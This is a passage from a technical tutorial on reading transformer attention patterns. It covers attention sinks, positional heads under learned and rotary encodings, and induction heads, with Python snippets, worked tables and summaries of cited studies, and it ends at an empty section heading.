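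$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W_Q) \cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j$$

The second term doesn't depend on the query position $i$, so if it is large for some key, it raises every token's attention score for that key.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations at three coordinates of the residual stream. In most later layers, the key matrices convert those coordinates into a key that points the same way as $b_Q$. For all other positions, the corresponding part of the key tends to point away from $b_Q$. This makes the second term large only for the first token.

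Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by altering the model and running it on 300 texts of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They averaged the attention weight on the first token over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12, using only queries from the second half of each text. If attention were spread evenly, the average would be about 0.03.

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first token |
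|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position signals at the same point | 0.557 |
| Remove the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
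| Zero the parts that read three random coordinates | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, then, the sink depends on position and hardly at all on which word comes first. The code in the previous section feeds GPT-2 the words "Anna lost her keys" with no marker in front, so the sink falls on "Anna". A thick arc from "keys" to "Anna" could look like a link between a possession and its owner when it is only the sink. One way to check is to put unrelated words before the sentence. If the arc moves to the new first word, it was due to the sink rather than a link to Anna.

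The table may make this account look more complete than it is. Removing the query biases still leaves 45% of the original attention on the first token, so other parts of the model contribute too. The whole circuit also doesn't carry over to other models. Many have no query bias and still form sinks, and Ran-Milo and colleagues cite studies that found sinks in transformers without MLPs and in others without position encodings. In the Llama and Qwen models, an early MLP also creates massive activations, but the rest of the circuit has to work differently where GPT-2's parts are missing. Removing a sink from another model therefore requires finding that model's own circuit first.

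### Three accounts of what the sink is for

Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how a model builds a sink, but they don't claim to explain why training produces one. The simplest explanation is that attending to the sink lets a head do nothing. The short value vectors, the apostrophe head and the effect of Softmax-1 all support this.

Attending to the sink can still affect the head's output, however. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector tends to point slightly against those of the other tokens, with a median cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2, so attending to it subtracts a little from what the head usually writes. A short vector with a very large weight can also outweigh everything else. When they multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector, the sink was most often the largest single contributor in about 60% of the heads of Llama 3.2 1B and 51% of those of Gemma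 7B. In the other three models, the most common type of head had no such dominant contributor.

Barbero and colleagues think the sink limits over-mixing. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's stream with a weighted average of other streams. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares repeated averaging to stirring paints of different colours, which swirl at first but eventually become one colour. A deep model with hundreds of heads needs some way to keep its tokens distinct, and a head that attends to the sink does no mixing.

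To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed BOS, and the attention patterns became smoother. But a model that relies on BOS might behave strangely without it for reasons unrelated to mixing. Their other evidence avoids this problem. The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They found the first pattern in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves.

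The idle-position and brake accounts are compatible, because mixing would slow if many heads did nothing. The disagreement is over whether a model needs sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. Sun and colleagues found that changing design choices, such as the size of the heads, could suppress sinks without making language modelling worse. They think sinks mainly push certain heads towards nearby tokens. Their result is evidence that the models they trained did not strictly need sinks, but a model without sinks may limit mixing by other means.

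In the third account, the model stores information in the sink and retrieves it later. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this view to a 2025 paper by Zhang, Khan and Papyan. It is hard to reconcile with a sink at the first token, because the causal mask prevents that position from reading the rest of the prompt, so it can't store anything from it. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, confirmed that the stream at BOS is nearly the same for every input in two Qwen models that process images and text. A sink at a later position could store information about the text before it, so the account remains possible there.

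Zhu and colleagues then let BOS attend to the whole prompt at one layer. They could now use the stream at BOS to identify which of 500 inputs it came from, with a peak accuracy of 68% in one model and 97% in the other, compared with 0.2% by guessing. Average accuracy on reasoning and comprehension tests rose in all five models they tried, though scores did not improve on every test. Later tokens also attended less to BOS, by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 52 in Qwen3-VL. Models can evidently use prompt information stored at the first token, but that position normally contains none.

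### Models with weaker sinks

Some newer designs let a head do nothing without a sink. In gated attention, the model multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token, so it can switch the head off. Rizwan and colleagues quote results from Qiu and colleagues (2025) for a model with 15 billion parameters. Gating reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. The drop in attention was smaller when all heads shared one gate, with the first token still receiving 30.1%.

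A drawing of a gated model can also mislead because the gate acts after the softmax and so doesn't appear in the attention weights. A head can put a weight of 0.9 on a name but write almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. The display should therefore show the gate's value beside the arcs.

Another approach gives each head a learned sink term, an extra entry in the softmax that belongs to no token. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS uses one. MiniMax also tried one, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that it absorbed most of the sink's attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the term out of its final design. In a model with a sink term, the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1, so a row sum below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the weights were extracted incorrectly.

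Linear-attention hybrids replace most softmax layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary instead of reading every earlier token. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has a context of one million tokens, 69 of the 93 layers are linear and the other 24 use gated attention. The linear layers compute no softmax weights, so they have no ordinary arcs to draw, but they may still have a sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) rewrites the computation of Mamba, another design without softmax attention, as a table of "hidden attention" and finds that the first token receives the largest share, which grows in deeper layers.

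In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues set out to test whether these designs remove the sink at a million tokens. They compared four small models: ordinary softmax attention, softmax with a gate, a hybrid modelled on Kimi K3, and the same hybrid with a different way of combining layers. They trained all four on texts of 96 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 768. One of the paper's tables gives its longest context as one million tokens, but they have only planned that run.

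At 96 tokens, the four models put 31.6%, 26.1%, 18.3% and 20.2% of their softmax attention on the first token. Repeated training runs of the first model alone differed by more than the four models did from each other, so Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison of architectures inconclusive. The gates had also not learned to close, averaging 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model from Qiu and colleagues. The hybrids never learned the retrieval task because their simplified linear layer lacked a correction step that Kimi's layer has. The clearest architectural result was that the gate halved the largest activations without reliably changing the sink, which is more evidence that the two can vary separately.

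### Measuring the sink and drawing around it

Researchers measure sinks in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the average weight on the first token. The other, the sink rate, is the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. Barbero and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of attention goes to the first token and the sink rate is also about 80%.

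Both measures depend on the length of the text. In the softmax model that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, but the preference for that token grew relative to an even share. They calculate an even share as one divided by the text length, which gives ratios of about 30 and 97. Under a causal mask, an even spread averaged over all queries gives the first token a larger share, about 4.4% and 0.8%, so the ratios are roughly 7 and 16.

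A display can draw the arcs to the sink, hide them, or hide them and rescale the other weights, as AttentionViz does when a user hides a token. Suppose one row of an almost idle head has weights of 0.90 on the first token and 0.06 and 0.04 on the next two, while a second head has 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38 on the same tokens. If the first token is hidden and the other weights are rescaled, both heads show 0.60 and 0.40.

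| Display | Almost idle head | Active head |
|---|---|---|
| Sink shown | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.57, 0.38 |
| Sink hidden | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.57, 0.38 |
| Sink hidden, rest rescaled | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 |

After rescaling, the two heads look identical, so the almost idle one appears to attend strongly to tokens other than the first. Rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the sink's share. The factor is 10 for a share of 0.90 and 100 for 0.99, so the heads with the least weight outside the sink are magnified the most.

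Leaving the sink in also crowds out other arcs, because a display that keeps only the top two per token uses one of them for the sink in nearly every row. Mudarisov and colleagues measured how tightly the contributions of the most-attended tokens cluster compared with the rest. For the top 16 tokens in Llama 3.2 1B, the score was about 0.6 without the sink and about 0.15 with it, so a list of "most attended tokens" should leave the sink out.

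The best compromise is to hide the arcs to the first token, leave the other weights unscaled, and print the sink share beside the head. With the table `A` from the previous section, two lines are enough:

```python
per_token = A[:, 0]                          # sink share at each token
per_head = A[A.shape[0] // 2:, 0].mean()     # average over the second half
```

The average leaves out the first half of the text because, as in the GPT-2 study, early tokens have few other places to attend to. The share at each token is also worth showing, for instance as a grey bar under the word. In a head like the one for apostrophes, gaps in the row of bars mark where the head attends mainly to other tokens, which an average over the whole text would hide.

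## Recognizing positional heads

A positional head's weights depend mainly on how far apart two tokens are, and hardly at all on which tokens they are. The best-known kind is the previous-token head, which gives each position information about the token just before it. Induction heads in later layers rely on that information. Positional heads are among the easiest to recognize in a drawing because they do the same thing at every token. However, other heads are easy to mistake for positional ones, since many heads with other functions also attend to nearby tokens.

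### Arcs of equal length

A previous-token head appears as a row of arcs that each span one token. If a head attends at a fixed offset of two or three tokens, the arcs are wider and overlap. A head that attends to the current token appears as a small loop at every token. A local head appears as a short fan of arcs from each token to the last few, often with the thickest arc at one particular distance.

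In a heat map, all cells at the same distance lie on a line parallel to the main diagonal, so equal arcs become a stripe, as in the earlier grid of a previous-token head. Here are three other positional heads on six tokens, with `#` for a large weight, `+` for a moderate one and `.` for a small one:

```
  itself           two back         last few tokens

  #                #                #
  . #              # .              + +
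  . . #            # . .            + + +
  . . . #          . # . .          . + + +
  . . . . #        . . # . .        . . + + +
  . . . . . #      . . . # . .      . . . + + +
```

The top rows of the middle pattern are irregular because the first two tokens have no token two places back. Many positional heads also put part of their weight on the attention sink, which adds a dark first column. A head with this column can still be read as positional as long as the stripe continues through the rest of the text.

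*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows both common cases in GPT-2 small. Layer 4, head 11 has the parallel slanted lines of a previous-token head. Several heads in layer 0 appear as horizontal lines, because each token attends mainly to itself.

### Distance from learned position vectors

A head needs some source of information about position to produce such a stripe. In GPT-2 the source is the learned vector $p_i$ that the model adds to the token embedding $e_i$ at position $i$. In the first layer, leaving out normalization and biases, the dot product of query and key splits into four terms:

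$$(e_i + p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j + p_j)^T = e_i W_{QK} e_j^T + e_i W_{QK} p_j^T + p_i W_{QK} e_j^T + p_i W_{QK} p_j^T$$

The last term depends only on the two positions. Training can make it largest when $j = i-1$. If it also varies much more from key to key than the other three terms, the head attends to the previous token whatever the words are.

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a blog post, separates the effects of position and token content in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Its author gave the model random tokens and computed one head's weights from the position vectors alone, then from the token embeddings alone. For a query at position 8, the position vectors put nearly all the weight on position 7, while the token embeddings put it all on the beginning-of-sequence marker. With both inputs, the head split most of its weight between the marker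 and position 7, and gave about 0.07 each to positions 6 and 8. The drawing of the combined weights therefore has a clear stripe, a faint one on either side and a dark first column.

Another head in the same layer attends most strongly to the token two back. Based on position vectors alone, its attention weights are about 0.59 on that token, 0.28 on the token one back and 0.10 on the token three back. The token embeddings flatten these weights further, so the head computes something like a weighted average of the last five tokens, which a display shows as a short fan of arcs.

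Training sets each position vector separately, so a stripe can have gaps. Using position vectors alone, the previous-token head in this model did not attend from position 1 to position 0, possibly because position 0 always held the marker during training.

### Distance from rotary encoding

Most newer models use rotary encoding instead. It adds nothing to the residual stream. It splits each query and key of length $d$ into $d/2$ pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own rate. At a rate of $g$ radians per token, the query arrow at position $i$ turns by $ig$ and the key arrow at position $j$ by $jg$, so the angle between them changes by $(i-j)g$. The score then depends on position only through the distance $i-j$:

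$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{k=1}^{d/2} \lVert q_i^{(k)} \rVert\, \lVert k_j^{(k)} \rVert \cos\left((i-j)\,g_k - \varphi_k\right)$$

Here $q_i^{(k)}$ and $k_j^{(k)}$ are the $k$-th pairs of the query and the key, and $\varphi_k$ is the angle between them before rotation. The learned matrices and the two tokens determine their lengths and $\varphi_k$. If, for any two tokens, a head makes $\varphi_k$ equal $r g_k$ in every pair, all the cosines reach 1 at distance $r$.

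In the standard scheme, the fastest pair turns 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a turn in just over six tokens. The slowest turns at about 1/10,000 of that rate. A slow pair can't pick out the previous token because its score is almost the same one token back as two. A fast pair separates neighbours, but its score soon repeats. The table shows a head tuned to distance 1, with one pair at 1 radian per token and another at 0.3. Each value is a fraction of that pair's maximum score.

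| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair at 1 radian | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Pair at 0.3 radians | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.41 | −0.37 | −0.29 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

With the fast pair alone, distance 7 scores cos(6), or 0.96 of the peak. Adding the slower pair lowers its score to 0.73 out of a possible 2. The softmax turns this into a large difference in attention. Suppose each pair can contribute up to 10 points to the scaled score, and the query can attend only to these nine tokens. With the fast pair alone, the head gives 0.56 of its attention to the previous token and 0.38 to the token seven back, so a heat map would show two stripes. With both pairs, the previous token gets 0.99.

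Two pairs are still too few for a longer text, because at distance 45 the fast pair has made almost exactly seven extra turns and the sum is back to 1.81, higher than for the tokens right beside the target. Real heads can combine many more pairs.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, examined which rotation rates Google's Gemma 7B uses. Each of its heads has 128 pairs. A pair can't add more to the dot product than the product of its query and key lengths, so they used each pair's average length over ten Shakespeare quotations as a measure of how much the model relies on it.

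Most of the length was in the slow pairs. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8, unlike the other 14, used the fastest pairs. Head 5 attended to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. A current-token head in the last layer also relied mostly on the fastest pairs, as did one in Llama 3.1 8B. Barbero and colleagues call this a remarkably consistent way to find positional heads, but they show examples and do not report how often it fails.

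They also prove that rotary encoding can make such heads arbitrarily sharp. The proof gives every token the same key and the same query, with a fixed angle between the two. Rotating by 1 radian per token never adds up to a whole number of turns, so only the target distance reaches the maximum score. Lengthening the vectors widens the differences between scores until the target's weight is as close to 1 as desired.

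Without position encoding, a single head can't act as a previous-token or current-token head. Suppose a text consists of the beginning-of-sequence marker and the same word twice. The two copies have identical keys, so the head gives them equal scores, and neither can get more than half the weight. A previous-token head would have to give nearly all the weight to the first copy, and a current-token head would have to give it to the second. The proof covers only a head in isolation. Barbero and colleagues note that a whole model can in principle recover positions from the causal mask. In this example, the second copy can attend to one more token than the first, so their residual streams can differ after one layer.

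The trained heads resemble the construction to different degrees. In Gemma's two current-token heads, the scores for the current token reached roughly 70% to 90% of the maximum that the vectors' lengths allow, so queries and keys pointed in nearly the same direction. In the previous-token head, the scores reached only about 20% to 45%. Barbero and colleagues expected this head to fall further short of the maximum because it also has to learn a rotation. Its pattern is still sharp, since in their short test text the previous token's score exceeded the current token's by at least 10.6 points, which makes its weight about 40,000 times as large or more.

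A head that relies on fast pairs can still respond to the words. The apostrophe head from the previous section uses the fastest pairs to check one token back, but it combines them with a slow pair that favours the beginning-of-sequence marker when there is no apostrophe. The purpose of current-token heads is unclear, since the residual stream already carries each token's information forward. Barbero and colleagues suggest that such heads may be a training "bug".

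### Scores for previous-token and local heads

For a text of $n$ tokens, the previous-token score is the average weight on the token one place back. The local-window score is the average share of attention that falls on the last $w$ tokens, usually including the current one:

$$S_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,i-1}, \qquad S_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j=\max(1,\,i-w+1)}^{i} a_{ij}$$

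With an attention pattern `A` from the earlier code, each takes one line. These versions skip the first few rows, where the sink would count as a nearby token:

```python
def previous_token_score(A):
    return A.diagonal(-1)[1:].mean()

def local_score(A, w=5):
    return A.triu(1 - w)[w:].sum(1).mean()
```

*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) applies both scores to all 192 heads of a 114-million-parameter model, using 50 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple stories. The three highest previous-token scores it lists are 0.971, 0.953 and 0.948. At that level, the only plausible reading of the pattern on those texts is that the heads attend to the previous token. Luger and colleagues also specify a previous-token score as one of the quantities for HeadVis's scatter plot.

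A local-window score is harder to judge because it depends on the length of the text. Over 64 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gets a five-token score of 0.27, since early tokens have few others to attend to. Over 1,024 tokens, the same head gets 0.03. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the weight on the current token and the four before it by the share that even attention would give them. Two heads in its model had ratios of about 13, which marks them as local, even though they put about half their attention on the first token, a strong sink.

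The width of the window also differs between studies. *BOSCH* (2026), which looks for heads that could work with only a short stretch of text, adds up a head's weights at each distance and takes the share within the window the head would be limited to. A previous-token head scores high on this measure and on the other two. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) defines "local" as the average over the tokens two to five back, so a pure previous-token head scores close to zero on that measure.

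### How the threshold changes the count

Counting a model's previous-token heads requires a cutoff. Xu divides the weight on the target token by a baseline for the other tokens. A ratio of 30 is enough to assign a head to a class, but a ratio of 100 is needed to count it as part of a previous-token circuit.

Xu's formula gives an even share as the baseline. On his 256-token texts the ratio could then never exceed 255, yet he reports values of up to 81,792. Such values are possible if the baseline is the head's own average weight on the other tokens, which is how he calculates the ratio for his smallest model. On that reading, this is the weight a head needs on the previous token:

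| Length of text | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 256 tokens | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.03 | 0.09 |

A head with a weight of 0.15 therefore passes only the lower cutoff on 256 tokens, both cutoffs on 1,024 tokens, and neither on 64 tokens.

In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, Xu ranked the heads by how varied their outputs were and classified the top 30. Nine were previous-token heads at a ratio of 30, but only one had an extreme value, 27,776, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.99. He also found one such head in each of two Pythia models. He had measured the weights only at the last token of each text, so he repeated the classification at five positions. Seven of the nine heads kept their label at all five. Most of the changes among positional heads were between "previous token" and "current token".

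Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, shows that the number of heads that qualify depends heavily on the type of criterion. He divided the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, excluding sinks, among twelve operations. Attention to the previous token was the largest share for 214 heads. Only one head in the model performed almost nothing but a single operation. When he merged the operations into four broad families, 191 heads counted as almost purely local.

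Ranking heads by score avoids the choice of cutoff but doesn't show how many positional heads a model has. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) takes the ten highest-scoring previous-token heads in BLOOM-560M and ten in Qwen2-0.5B, so both models have ten by definition. Giving each head's score along with the length of the texts is more informative.

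### Replacing the words

If distance alone produces the arcs, they should stay in place when the words change. To test this, keep the first token, so that the sink stays the same, replace all the others with random tokens, and compute the pattern again. For the GPT-2 head that Vig and Belinkov drew, the test looks like this:

```python
import torch

ids = inputs["input_ids"]          # use a text of 50 tokens or more
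new = torch.randint(0, tok.vocab_size, ids.shape)
new[:, 0] = ids[:, 0]
B = model(new, output_attentions=True).attentions[4][0, 11]
```

A positional head should show the same stripe in `B` as in the original pattern, though perhaps fainter. If it does, the head doesn't need particular words to attend this way. Some words might still override the pattern, so the test is worth repeating on several ordinary texts.

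Shuffling the original tokens changes the text less than replacing them at random, because it keeps the vocabulary, but the average score can then be misleading. The apostrophe head attends to the previous token wherever that token is an apostrophe. Shuffling moves the apostrophes and their arcs, but the number of arcs stays about the same, and so does the previous-token score. Distinguishing this head from a positional one requires comparing the patterns token by token or using random replacements, which remove most of the apostrophes.

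The head that Luger and colleagues describe in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which joins the pieces of split words and years, could also be mistaken for a previous-token head. On a list of years such as 1776 and 1812, each of which splits into "1" and the other three digits, its arcs of length one appear all along the text. Suppose half the tokens are second pieces that give 0.9 of their attention to the piece before, and the rest attend to the sink. The previous-token score is then 0.45, enough to pass both of Xu's cutoffs on 256 tokens. In prose where one token in twenty is a second piece, the score would be 0.045. In a drawing, the gaps between the arcs distinguish this head from a previous-token head. Shuffling the tokens also distinguishes them, because it separates the pieces and removes most of this head's arcs.

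Vig and Belinkov measured how much a head's pattern varies across texts. They averaged the head's weight for each pair of positions over many sentences, then scored how far individual sentences departed from that average on a scale from 0 to 1. They excluded attention to the first token, and used only the first ten tokens of each sentence so that every position had enough data. Layer 4, head 11 had the lowest score in GPT-2 small, 0.004, so its pattern was practically the same for every sentence.

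The same head matched grammar best of all 144. On average, 42% of its attention connected words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. But a head that always attends one token back would get the same result without any information about grammar, because a token in these sentences has a 42% chance of a grammatical relation with its neighbour. Someone who saw only that figure, or a few arcs from nouns to their adjectives, might therefore mistake this head for a syntactic one.

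## Recognizing induction heads

An induction head's arcs depend on repetition, unlike a positional head's, which stay in place when the words change. At each token, the head finds an earlier occurrence of the same token, attends to the token that came after it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If "Anna Lind" appears in a text, the arc from a later "Anna" ends at "Lind", and "Lind" becomes a more likely prediction. The head follows the same rule for any pair of tokens, so it also works on nonsense that was not in the training data. Researchers therefore usually look for induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens.

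### Arcs in a repeated sequence

Take the sequence A B C D A B C D, where each letter stands for a random token, and put a start marker `*` in front. Only one A comes before the second A, and B followed it. An induction head's arc from the second A therefore ends at the first B, three positions back. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier occurrence itself, so its arc ends at the first A, four positions back. Here are ideal versions of both heads:

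```
        induction head              duplicate-token head

        * A B C D A B C D           * A B C D A B C D
   *    #                           #
   A    # .                         # .
   B    # . .                       # . .
   C    # . . .                     # . . .
   D    # . . . .                   # . . . .
   A    . . # . . .                 . # . . . .
   B    . . . # . . .               . . # . . . .
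   C    . . . . # . . .             . . . # . . . .
   D    . . . . . # . . .           . . . . # . . . .
```

No token in the first block repeats an earlier one, so both heads attend to the marker, as idle heads often do. Without a marker, the first A would probably be the attention sink, and an arc from the second A to the first could come from either a match or idle attention. In the last row, the induction head's arc from the final D ends at the second A, which followed the first D. The head therefore predicts that the block will start a third time.

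For a block of length $L$, the induction arcs span $L-1$ tokens and the duplicate-token arcs span $L$. If the block occurs more than twice, each head can also attend to older copies, so the heat map can show several parallel stripes. For a copy $k$ blocks back, the induction arcs span $kL-1$ tokens and the duplicate-token arcs span $kL$.

One block length isn't enough to identify the head. When $L$ is 4, a positional head that always attends three tokens back draws the same arcs in the second block as an induction head. It differs from the ideal induction head by only one clear arc in the first block, from D to A, and a score that averages over the second block would miss that. Changing the block length separates them:

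| Block length | Induction arc | Duplicate-token arc | Head with a fixed offset of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 25 | 24 | 25 | 3 |

An arc that spans four tokens could come from a duplicate-token head at $L=4$ or an induction head at $L=5$, so the reader needs to know the block length $L$ to tell them apart.

In ordinary text, a head could attend to words that would plausibly come next without matching the current token to an earlier copy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) rule this out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by using random tokens. Some natural repetitions are also useless as tests. In "ha ha ha", the token after a "ha" is another "ha", so an arc between two of them fits both a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token and an induction head, which attends to the token after an earlier copy.

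### How two heads find the match

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. They traced the match to two heads working in sequence. On A B C D A B C D, the heads do the following:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from the first B to the first A. Its OV circuit writes "the token before me was A" into the residual stream at B, in different directions from those that encode B itself.
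2. In the next layer, the induction head computes a query from the second A. Its key matrix reads the part of each stream that describes the preceding token.
3. The key at the first B matches the query, so most of the attention goes there.
4. The induction head's OV circuit reads the identity of B from that stream and raises the prediction of B.

This is what the query at the second A has to choose from:

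| Position | Its own token | The token before it | Match with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | A | start marker | no |
| First B | B | A | yes |
| First C | C | B | no |
| First D | D | C | no |
| Second A | A | D | no |

If the key matrix read the second column instead of the third, the same query would match the first A, and the head would be a duplicate-token head. In an induction head, the attended token's own identity hardly affects the attention weight but determines what the head copies.

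A single attention layer can't do this. The score between two positions depends only on their two streams, and on entering the first layer the stream at B contains no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key mixes in the previous position's key:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a separate $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. With this shortcut, one-layer models learned to use earlier text to improve their later predictions, which ordinary one-layer models barely do. Two-layer models learned to do this earlier in training than usual.

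Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 also has a second mechanism, which starts with an arc from the second A to the first. An earlier head copies the first A's position vector into the residual stream at the second A. The induction head then transforms that vector to match the position one token later, where B is. The earlier head's arcs look like those of a duplicate-token head, and the induction head has its usual arcs. Someone who finds induction arcs but no previous-token head feeding them may be looking at this version. It needs position vectors in the residual stream, which rotary encoding doesn't add.

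A replication estimated how much of a head's behaviour the ideal arcs capture. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the 2022 paper, describes replacing trained attention patterns in two-layer models with idealized ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row, as in A B C … A B, recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect, even in a very small model, depended on attention that neither rule describes.

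### Scores for matching and copying

The arcs show only the prefix matching. The head's OV circuit determines whether it then raises or lowers the prediction of the attended token. Olsson and colleagues therefore require an induction head to show both prefix matching and copying, and they score each separately.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that directly followed the same token in earlier repeats. For a block of length $L$ that occurs twice after a marker at position 0, it is the first of these two formulas, and the second is the corresponding score for a duplicate-token head:

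$$S_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} a_{i,\,i-L+1}, \qquad S_{\text{dup}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} a_{i,\,i-L}$$

With the model loaded earlier, the code is short:

```python
def repeated_pattern(L, layer, head):
    block = torch.randint(0, tok.vocab_size, (1, L))
    start = torch.tensor([[tok.bos_token_id]])
    ids = torch.cat([start, block, block], dim=1)
    out = model(ids, output_attentions=True)
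    return out.attentions[layer][0, head]

def prefix_matching_score(A, L):
    return A.diagonal(1 - L)[-L:].mean()

def duplicate_token_score(A, L):
    return A.diagonal(-L)[-L:].mean()
```

An induction head should keep a high matching score, averaged over several random blocks, at several values of `L`. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.03 on both measures at a block length of 25.

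Olsson and colleagues used four repeats of 25 tokens, and Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used four repeats of 50. With four repeats, a token can have up to three earlier copies and can divide its attention among them. An average over all these weights could not exceed 0.5, but Crosbie and Shutova report scores of up to 0.98, so they must have added up each token's weights first or counted only one earlier copy. Using two repeats avoids this ambiguity because each token then has at most one earlier copy.

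To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output directly into changes in the logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. They subtract the average change, keep only the increases, and compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sample. The score ranges from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the logit of the attended token.

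They give both scores for three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps to translate | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Recognizes a pattern of categories | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head has sharper induction arcs than the literal copier but raises the logit of the attended token much less. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further, which a direct conversion into logits can't capture. Their models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads with high matching scores and negative copying scores. A drawing of such a head would look like an ordinary induction head, even though the head lowers the logit of the token at the end of each arc.

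Heads labeled "induction" also vary widely in their matching scores. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more. S and colleagues apply the label to five heads of their small model that score between 0.19 and 0.25, all in the same layer. They measured attention after matching tokens in simple stories, where many tokens have few or no matches, so their scores aren't comparable with those from repeated random blocks. A test on random blocks would show whether these heads are weak induction heads or strong ones that had little to match in the stories.

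### The 2022 evidence

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to better predict later text by using earlier text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in average loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They analyzed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training.

In the models with more than one layer, this ability appeared abruptly. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable. Heads with high prefix-matching scores formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models did not develop these heads and gained little of the ability.

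The changes in individual predictions also fit the behavior of induction heads. On the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the models became better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test for cause and effect, they ran more than 50,000 ablations, all in models of up to six layers. Each ablation removed one head's output and kept every attention pattern as it had been in the intact model. In models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads. Because the patterns were frozen, the results measure what a head's output contributes to the prediction but not its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore be essential to induction and show little effect when removed.

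The evidence was weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues rate the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning as strongly supported in small models without MLPs, moderately supported by ablations in small models with MLPs, and supported only by correlations in large models. They had about 15 snapshots of each large model, so two changes that seem simultaneous could have happened at different points in training. A third development could also have caused both changes. If the models were learning at that point to combine heads across layers in general, other kinds of head could have formed alongside the induction heads and contributed to in-context learning.

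### Ablations in larger models

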